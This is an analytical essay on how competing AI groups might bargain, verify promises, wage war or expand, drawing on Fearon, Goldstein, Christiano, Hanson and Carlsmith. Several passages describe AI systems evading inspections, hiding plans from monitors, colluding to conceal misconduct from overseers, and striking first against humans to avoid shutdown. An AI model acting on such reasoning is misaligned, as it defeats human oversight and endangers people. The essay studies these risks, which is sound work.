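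In another experiment, agents running on the Kimi K2 model wrote programs to play against each other. After ten rounds, the agents saw the results and rewrote their programs, and they did this ten times. Each program could read its opponent's current code, but its agent had seen only the previous version of that code. The researchers told some agents just to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to deceive where it helped.

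Only the deceptive agents used feints, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents often wrote countermeasures. Results were similar in a second game, in which players collected coins and could take each other's. This is encouraging, but an agent that fell for a trick could rewrite its program before the next match, while a state that lost its army by relying on a false promise might not get another chance.

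### A successor built by both sides

Two AI systems could avoid relying on promises by building a single successor that serves both. The merged minds that Millidge describes might pursue a weighted combination of their members' aims, giving more weight to more powerful members. In the example, the two sides would merge while the declining side was still ahead. The rising side would then have no separate forces to back later demands for more.

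The weights may not match the split they produce. If each side values every additional unit equally, a successor that maximises 0.6 times the declining side's share plus 0.4 times the rising side's will give everything to the declining side, because each unit counts for more there. If each side's satisfaction instead grows with the logarithm of its share, the same weights produce a 60:40 split. Two expansionist AIs that value every additional unit equally would therefore need to specify the split itself.

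Each party would also have to check that the other hadn't hidden a loyalty in the training data. This would be difficult, because a model can pass on a trait such as a preference for owls to another model trained on lists of numbers it generated.

### Inspectors that forget

Proving your strength or intentions can mean revealing secrets. In 1904, Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of beating Russia if it attacked immediately, while Russia's leaders thought Japan wouldn't dare. Fearon points out that Japan couldn't have explained how it planned to win without making victory less likely. An AI group that opened its weights to a rival would risk even more, because the rival could copy them or search them for weaknesses.

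The joint inspection teams that Shulman imagined, made up of copies from each side, could avoid this problem. A team would run inside a program whose code everyone could read, which would protect the inspectors from tampering. It would watch feeds from the inspected site. Its members could send only short, public messages, to keep them from using secret codes, and each could raise the alarm independently.

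The team would also return regularly to its saved state and forget everything it had seen. A country could then admit inspectors to its most secret sites with little fear that they would help an enemy plan an attack. Human inspectors can't erase their memories, and in the 1990s Iraq accused United Nations weapons inspectors of spying for the United States, with some justification.

### What inspectors can check

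These methods work only if inspectors can tell what a system will do. DupocBot is short enough to read in full, but nobody can yet read a large model's aims from its weights. Simon Goldstein notes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI systems find their own strategies during training and can behave unexpectedly in new situations. Inspectors could test a model thoroughly and still not know whether it would keep a promise in a crisis unlike any of the tests.

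The parties could instead rely on something simpler than the model, such as a short program that controls access to a data centre and transfers 60% of its computing time to the other side each year. Inspectors would then need to understand only that program and the equipment it ran on. This could work for chips, electricity or money, but no short program could have enforced Russian restraint in the Balkans.

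Inspectors also need to know that they are examining the system in use. They can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that two files are identical, but they must also learn which file the machines are running and what instructions it has received. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests. An AI system might likewise behave well only when it recognised an inspection.

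Hidden sites make verification harder. Suppose a group breaks a treaty at 10 of its 1,000 declared data centres. Inspectors who visit 100 at random will miss all ten about 35% of the time, and those who visit 300 will miss them about 3% of the time. But random visits to declared sites won't find an eleventh site that the group never declared.

Monitoring may become harder as AI advances. People can now read many of the messages that agents send one another, but Millidge expects AIs to exchange their internal states directly. He thinks AIs might monitor each other so well that deception would be almost impossible. That may be right for systems with similar designs, but a person or a very different AI might be unable to interpret the exchange. A system that knew which of its internal states others could read might also learn to hide its plans elsewhere.

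### How reliable a promise must be

A promise doesn't have to be certain to prevent a war. In the example, suppose the rising side promises 0.6, and the declining side will get 0.45 if the promise fails. If q is the chance that it holds, the declining side will accept if

0.6q + 0.45(1 − q) > 0.55,

which means that q must be above two-thirds. If a broken promise would leave it with only 0.35, q must be above 80%.

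Retraining makes long-term promises less reliable. Suppose a developer replaces its model every six months, and each new model has a 98% chance of keeping its predecessor's promise. The promise then has about a 67% chance of surviving ten years, or 20 models. If the developer replaces its model every three months, the chance falls to about 45%. A treaty between AI groups would therefore have to cover how they trained their successors, as well as the models they were running when they signed it.

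### War between AI and humanity

Goldstein uses Fearon's theory to examine a possible war between humans and AI systems that have conflicting goals and roughly human-level power. He argues that both sides could act rationally and still go to war. Humanity would be the declining side because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly, and might eventually improve themselves.

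The most important bargains would also change the balance of power, as Finland's giving up its islands might have done. People would want to be able to switch the AIs off, but an AI that agreed to this would be weaker in every later dispute. If people let AIs improve themselves, humanity would then be the weaker side.

Both sides could also misjudge their chances. Nobody knows how to convert a test score into a probability of military victory, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. Goldstein adds that people who expect AIs to stay obedient may think humanity is certain to win.

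Such a war might also be hard to limit. Enemies often spare each other's cities and civilians because each has its own to protect. AIs might have neither, in which case they would gain nothing from a rule against attacking cities and civilians.

Goldstein's suggestions include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth and trading with AIs. He even considers giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have borders to respect. Today's AI systems don't have the independent resources to fight a war against humans. But under the theory, a war could start just because humans expect worse terms later and the AIs can't promise otherwise, even if the AIs don't hate people or want conquest.

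AIs may eventually be better than people at making verifiable promises. A parliament has no code for an AI to inspect, and it can't stop a later parliament from changing the law. These limits may not matter much in Fearon's model, where the promise that averts a preventive war has to come from the rising side, presumably the AIs. But an AI that expected people to break an agreement and switch it off might also have a reason to strike first.

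### Threats and races to commit

The declining side could also commit itself to fighting later unless it got good terms. Fearon points out that this would keep its bargaining power from falling. In the example, the commitment could raise its later share from 0.35 to 0.45, which is still less than the 0.55 it expects from war now. After a smaller shift in power, the same kind of commitment might be enough to keep the peace.

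Binding threats can also be used for extortion. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), programs that read each other can sustain any feasible outcome, including very unequal ones, that gives each player at least what it could secure by itself.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, one player could submit a program that defects 60% of the time if the other player always cooperates, and defects every time otherwise. If the victim always cooperates, it gets an average of 1.2 and the extortionist gets 4.2. The victim would get only 1 by always defecting, so it does better to give in.

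The side that commits first has the advantage. Suppose two equally strong sides are dividing something worth 1, and each expects 0.45 from a war, after losing 0.05 to the fighting. If one side binds itself to fight unless it gets 0.54, the other accepts the remaining 0.46 because that is slightly better than war. If both make the same threat at once, they fight. The incentive to commit first is stronger if war is more destructive. If each side would lose 0.2 in a war, the first to commit could demand 0.69, but two simultaneous threats would leave each side with only 0.3.

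AI systems could make such threats within milliseconds, before either had read the other's code. Mobilisation had a similar effect in 1914, though over several days, because armies that had begun to mobilise were hard to stop. Fearon argues that leaders believed so strongly in the advantage of striking first that a few steps towards mobilisation were enough to commit both sides to war.

AI groups might avoid a race by agreeing that no commitment takes effect until the other side has had time to read it and reply. A group that expected to win the race would have little reason to agree, so such a rule would be easier to adopt before anyone knew who was fastest.

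### Dividing a victim

Enforceable agreements can also make conquest easier. European states that gained territory were often expected to let their rivals gain some too. Fearon explains that this practice, known as "compensation", reduced the rivals' incentive to start a preventive war. The land often came from a weaker state.

In 1772, Russia, Prussia and Austria each annexed part of Poland. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and the partition helped settle Austria's objections to Russia's gains. After two more partitions, in 1793 and 1795, Poland had no territory left, and it did not become independent again until 1918.

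Suppose three great powers each have 30% of a region's military strength and their victim has 10%. If one power takes the victim's whole share, it will have 40%, so the other two have a reason to stop it. If each takes a third of that share, they all end up with about 33%, and none gains on the others. The victim depended on their rivalry for protection, so it loses that protection when they agree to the split.

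Mistrust has sometimes ended pacts to divide another country. Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland in 1939, but Germany attacked the Soviet Union less than two years later. AI groups that could read each other's programs might make more durable pacts. Three of them could bind themselves to attack a fourth, split its chips equally and punish any member that took more than its share.

The victims could also be the people in charge of the AIs. Some safety methods use one AI to check another's work and report any misconduct. If each AI would gain by reporting the other, but both would do better if neither did, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation means hiding the truth. Duclaux and colleagues found in simulations that players that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation, and that more cooperation also emerged when successful strategies could spread. They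 conclude that it is important to control how much AIs know about one another.

### Who is included in an agreement

A binding promise restrains expansion when everyone it could harm is a party to it. In the 1914 example, both sides have to agree, and the rising side gives up gains it could otherwise have demanded later. Poland's neighbours did not need Poland's consent to partition it. A small AI group or a weak state would therefore be safer if partners had bound themselves to defend it, or if the large powers had already promised not to divide anyone.

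Promises that fixed each side's share would also preserve any existing inequality. A group with 70% of all computing power could sign a treaty that let it keep 70% permanently. The treaty would stop expansion, but it would also end the competition that might have reduced the group's share. An expansionist group would therefore have good reason to grow as much as it could before signing.

The effect on selection depends on what inspectors can see. If they can check only promises, an expansionist group can sign the same treaties as anyone else and look for victims among groups the treaties don't cover. If they could also read its aims, other groups might refuse to deal with it or unite against it early, and its values would become a disadvantage. This would not restrain a group strong enough to do without partners, or one that did not want a bargain.

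## Pure expanders and restrained rivals: selection on values or on behaviour

An expansionist group's neighbours can copy its behaviour, just as it can copy theirs by signing treaties. Suppose one AI group wants only to grow, and another wants to cure diseases. The second could build data centres as fast as the first for 30 years and then start on the diseases. During those 30 years the two groups would grow equally fast, so competition would select for expansionist behaviour without making expansionist values more common.

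### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considered people competing with an AI whose goals conflict with theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that whoever holds it can decide later what to use it for. Money and general-purpose chips are flexible, but a factory that can make only paperclips is not.

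The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who has it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. The proof works because both players can make the same moves. In a competition over the future, some rivals may be unable or unwilling to copy the others.

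If the assumption holds, a group that starts with 10% of the world's resources should end up with about 10% of the influence, whatever its values. Christiano discussed many ways the assumption could fail. He also noted that people who care less than average about the distant future will have less influence over it, which may give an AI a one-time advantage. For example, suppose an expansionist AI has 10% of all resources and saves all of it for the long run, while people have the other 90% but save only a third. The AI then holds 10 of the 40 percentage points saved, so its share rises to 25% and stops there.

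The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of what the universe has to offer. He also doubted that people could copy an AI's strategies. An AI that defers to its users will go along with their mistakes, and they are likely to misunderstand a complicated strategy that a rival is using. Christiano answered that users wouldn't need to choose the strategy themselves. They could ask their AI to acquire flexible influence and make sure they stayed in control of it. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier case for the safety of such AI had relied on much narrower requests, such as scheduling an appointment. An AI that can compete on its users' behalf has to make many decisions that they can't check.

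### The price of spending early

Suppose a pure expander reinvests everything it produces, while a rival of the same size spends a share c of its output on other things, such as medicine or art. The rival then grows at 1 − c times the expander's rate. When the expander has doubled n times, the rival's size relative to the expander's is

2^((1 − c)n) / 2^n = 2^(−cn).

| Share spent on other things (c) | After 20 doublings | After 44 doublings | After 100 doublings |
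|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| 5% | 50% | 22% | 3% |
| 20% | 6% | 0.2% | 0.0001% |

A rival that spends 5% on things other than expansion falls to half the expander's size by the time the expander has doubled 20 times, and to one thirty-second after 100 doublings. Franklin's colonists would have needed 500 years to double 20 times. At the rate the world's capacity to run AI models was growing in 2026, 20 doublings would take about 11 years.

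But growth has to stop somewhere. It takes about 44 doublings to get from the energy humanity uses today to the whole output of the sun, and about 80 to reach the output of all the stars in the Milky Way. A group that spent 1% of its output on other things throughout the first 44 doublings would still end up about three-quarters of the expander's size. Modest spending is therefore dangerous mainly if the competition continues far beyond the solar system.

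A rival that postpones all such spending has a c of zero and loses nothing. But if it begins spending while the expander still has room to grow, its relative size starts to fall. Waiting until nobody can expand further is safest, though even then the rival has to defend what it holds.

Suppose the expander puts all its output into weapons. If defence takes a tenth of the output that attack does, a rival of equal size needs only a tenth of its output for defence and can use the rest as it likes. If defence takes as much output as attack, the rival has to match the expander's weapons and never gets to use its savings. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noted that people often tell him defence would be easier in space, but he was not convinced that anyone could be so confident.

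### Why rulers could seldom wait

Frederick William I of Prussia, who reigned from 1713 to 1740, came close to a strategy of growing now and spending later. He cut the cost of his court, roughly doubled the army to about 80,000 men and saved about 8 million thalers, but he seldom went to war. He couldn't control what his heir would do with the army and the money. He died in May 1740, and in December his son Frederick II used both to invade Silesia.

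Most rulers couldn't save on this scale. In farming societies, most output went on the food, clothing and shelter people needed to survive. Kings also had to reward their supporters. A king who asked his nobles to wait 30 years for their lands might lose the throne to a cousin who promised to grant them immediately.

An autonomous AI group would have fewer reasons to hurry than people who own AI systems. Its instances don't get hungry or old, and it could keep an exact record of what it was saving for. A company or government that used its AI only for growth would have to persuade shareholders who want dividends, or voters who want hospitals, to accept very little for decades.

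A group that imitated expanders for long enough might also come to share their values. If it rewarded each new model for growth, training could produce models that valued growth for its own sake, much as OpenAI's training made its agents more likely to break into systems they were supposed to leave alone. Carlsmith described a general pressure towards treating useful things, such as power, as valuable in themselves. After 30 years of behaving like an expander, a group that set out to cure diseases could want expansion for its own sake. Selection on behaviour would then have changed the group's values, but only because it failed to preserve its original aims through training.

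### Hanson's colonisation frontier

Waiting also helps little if the competition consumes whatever the group was saving. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, analysed how this might happen among colonists spreading between the stars. Each colony grows on the resources of an "oasis", such as the surroundings of a star, and then launches "seeds" to found new colonies farther out. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land keeps it.

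Some astronomers expected selection to work against expansion in space. Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive the limits set by the distances between stars. Carl Sagan and William Newman thought aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their own weapons before they got far. Hanson argued instead that, if colonists' values vary and colonies act independently for long enough, the fastest colonists will end up at the frontier, whatever most civilisations are like.

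An example shows why this is so wasteful. Suppose every colony grows for 100 years and then launches 1,000 seeds at a tenth of the speed of light, and that 90% of the seeds die for every ten light-years they travel. A cautious lineage sends its seeds ten light-years. About 100 survive, and each generation takes 200 years, so the lineage advances at 5% of the speed of light. A reckless lineage sends its seeds 30 light-years. On average only one survives, but each generation covers three times the distance in 400 years, so the lineage advances at 7.5% of the speed of light. After 2,000 years the reckless lineage has reached 150 light-years from home and the cautious one 100.

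Any lineage at the frontier with more than one surviving seed per colony can make the same trade-off, sending its seeds farther or launching them sooner to pull ahead with fewer survivors. Hanson concluded that at a stable frontier exactly one seed from each colony survives on average, so enormous growth at the oases produces almost nothing but seeds that die on the way. Wide separation also encourages such gambles, because a lineage with copies in thousands of places loses little if any one of them dies.

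The result depends on what the colonists do once they fall behind the frontier. In his model they are in a hurry to catch up, so few stay, and they may leave most of the resources in large regions unused. A lineage that wanted to build a civilisation could follow the same strategy at the frontier, then settle wherever it had fallen too far behind to catch up. Its seeds would have to carry instructions to do so, but these could add very little to the information a seed already needs. If the instructions slowed a seed by one part in a trillion, it would arrive less than four days late after a journey of 10 billion years.

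The expansion of the universe also moves distant galaxies out of reach of any seed, so the race can't continue forever. Even so, a group that won half of all the oases by burning most of what they contained would have little left to use.

### Races that nobody wants

Carlsmith argued that discussions of competition often confuse two problems. In the first, everyone would prefer a different outcome. Suppose two groups each want half a galaxy, but racing for it burns 80% of the resources, leaving each with 10% of the galaxy instead of 50%. Both would sign an agreement to expand slowly if they could trust it. Arms races have the same structure, and Carlsmith was fairly optimistic that better technology would help groups make such agreements.

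The second problem arises when one of the groups likes the race. Carlsmith called such agents "locusts", though he later regretted the name and suggested "power maximisers" instead. They want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and have no reason to save anything for later. If burning a galaxy gets them to the next one 1% sooner, they will burn it. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would not, because it would need the galaxy to make paperclips. It could therefore agree with its rivals to slow down, but a locust would gain nothing from the agreement.

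Many expansionists would be easier to bargain with than a locust. A group that values holding territory or resources has a reason not to destroy them, and a group that wants as many copies of itself as possible needs somewhere to run them. Either might accept a slower race in return for a larger share of what remained. Agreement is impossible only if the expansionist values fast growth, or consumption itself, more than anything its rivals could offer.

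Carlsmith conceded that locusts suit his argument because he could pick the worst competitor from all possible values, and that real competition might never produce one. He was less reassuring about milder cases, because a group doesn't have to be a complete locust to beat one that is slightly more careful with its resources, and the winner's successors may face the same choice.

### Constraints, people and successors

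A group may also be unwilling to copy a rival's strategy. If it refuses to lie, steal or kill, it can't copy a rival that does all three. And it may reject a strategy that depends on making others suffer, because using it would destroy some of what the group was competing to protect.

These refusals have benefits as well as drawbacks. A group that has never broken a promise may get offers that nobody would make to a liar, particularly if its partners can inspect its code. Liberal societies have competed well for about a century, but Carlsmith thought this record was too short to show that they always would, given how many kinds of society nobody has tried. Restraint hurts a group most when a rival can gain a decisive advantage from a single betrayal, because the rival's bad reputation would then come too late to matter.

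People who need protection create a different handicap. An AI group that looks after a human population has to keep farms, water and a breathable atmosphere, while its rival needs none of these. Suppose the protection costs a fixed amount equal to half of the group's initial output, and both groups reinvest everything else. Once the rival has doubled n times, the protective group's relative size is

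0.5 + 0.5 × 2^(−n).

It falls to 75% after one doubling and then levels off at 50%, because keeping the same number of people takes a trivial share of output as output grows. This is a one-time loss of the kind Christiano described, though a large one. If the population's consumption grew as fast as output, the loss would continue with every doubling, as in the table.

The formula leaves out threats. A rival could threaten to poison the water supply, and the protective group would have to take the threat seriously even if its own machines were safe. Being larger might not help the group much, since guarding every city is harder than attacking one.

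A third handicap comes from caring about what one's successors value. Suppose a careful group and a careless one each take three months to train a new model, and the careful group takes another month to check that the model has kept its aims. In five years the careless group produces 20 generations and the careful one 15. If every generation raises output by 20%, the careful group ends up with about 40% of the careless group's output.

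The main reason to doubt that values and competition will ever fully decouple is that preserving aims may take time or resources. If it does, groups that preserve their aims less strictly will grow faster, and selection can then act on the variation they allow. Those who expect decoupling argue that advanced AIs will preserve their aims exactly and copy one another's strategies, so the values present at the start will last.

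The careless group's success doesn't mean that expansionist values win, because its twentieth model may have goals that its first would have opposed, such as staying on a single planet. Competition also disadvantages any AI with a rigid goal, including one that only pursues making paperclips, because it too has to check that its successors share that goal. This kind of competition favours groups that tolerate changes in their goals, up to a point. A group that took no care at all would leave successors that had little in common with it and no reason to work together.

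The strength of the pressure depends on how much effort checking takes. Storing a file without errors already takes little effort, but testing a new model's values takes much more, and this may remain true as long as models keep changing. If progress slowed and groups could run the same trusted model for decades, careful groups would lose very little by checking.

### Does competition produce good values?

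Millidge argues that many values such as kindness exist because they helped our ancestors compete, which challenges the assumption so far that a competitor would do better without them. Affection and friendship let animals exchange help, curiosity makes them explore, and anger deters cheating. Envy helps stop any one member of a group from becoming too powerful. Societies then turned these drives into ideas they could teach, such as duty and justice. He doubts that weaker competition would have produced the same values, because most random changes do not lead to anything good.

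Cooperation pays only under certain conditions, and repeated dealing is one of the most important. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the last section, which pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and pays 5 for betraying a cooperator. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, and let δ be the chance that there will be another round. Cooperating is at least as good as betrayal if

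3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.5. AIs that last for centuries and never forget a betrayal should meet this condition easily. But an AI that could destroy its partner in one move wouldn't have to expect another round.

Millidge lists several other ways AIs might differ from our ancestors. One AI might be so much stronger than the rest that it doesn't need allies. An AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staplers may have less to trade than two people who each want many things. He also regards rules like "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts for people who can't work out the consequences of every theft. An AI clever enough to work them out might still cooperate nearly all the time, but it would be calculating when to betray its partners instead of holding anything a moral philosopher would call a value.

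Several people who replied to his talk thought this conceded too much. One compared an AI's cooperation to using a particular calendar, a habit people drop as soon as a better one comes along. Someone who is friendly only because it benefits them will stop when it doesn't. Another pointed out that companies keep agreements and protect their reputations, but nobody would want a world containing only companies. AIs could cooperate very well with one another and leave people out, as people have mostly done with other animals. A third said evolution could have made social animals with instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

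Millidge largely agreed that competition doesn't reliably produce goodness. He defended the weaker claim that it can, and did in human evolution. He accepted that AI cooperation might not include humans or resemble the values people admire.

That weaker claim is well supported, but it has little bearing on expansion. The nomads Ibn Khaldun described could conquer their neighbours because they were loyal and generous to one another. A group of AIs might likewise develop friendship, fairness and a strong sense of duty among its members while taking everyone else's chips. Competition that favours cooperation restrains expansion only when the potential victims are worth more as partners than as conquests, or have partners of their own.

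### What it would cost to prevent pure expanders

If groups can't bargain with pure expanders, they may have to stop anyone from creating them or letting them grow strong. Carlsmith mentioned bans on building such agents, and limits on reproduction, military power, space colonisation and technical progress. He compared this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

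Enforcing a ban on expansionist values would require a great deal of control. Inspectors would have to recognise those values before they did harm, even though a model can conceal its aims. They would also have to watch for similar tendencies inside their own organisation, where departments compete for budgets and staff. A ban that left out one powerful state would weaken the states that obeyed it.

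The control could itself be a disaster. Carlsmith worried about totalitarian government, about incompetent officials who protected themselves from competition, and about a uniform culture that stopped learning. If a ban reduced the chance of a takeover by pure expanders from 10% to 2% but created a 12% chance of permanent tyranny, it would do more harm than good, assuming the two outcomes were equally bad. A narrower ban that reduced the chance of takeover only to 5%, and created a 1% chance of tyranny, would be worth having.

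How bad a takeover by pure expanders would be is also uncertain. They would probably have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and fight one another, and Carlsmith thought all such minds might be conscious. Their world might have as much variety and fighting as nature does. But he thought it could also be terrible or empty, and he concluded that the best futures would probably require restraining competition a good deal, despite the dangers.

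Restraint would have to come early. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argued that how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era determines whether they live sustainably or exploit their surroundings as fast as they can. Before anyone leaves the solar system, a government could inspect every launch site. If a seed left at close to the speed of light, nothing sent a year later could overtake it before it reached the nearest stars.
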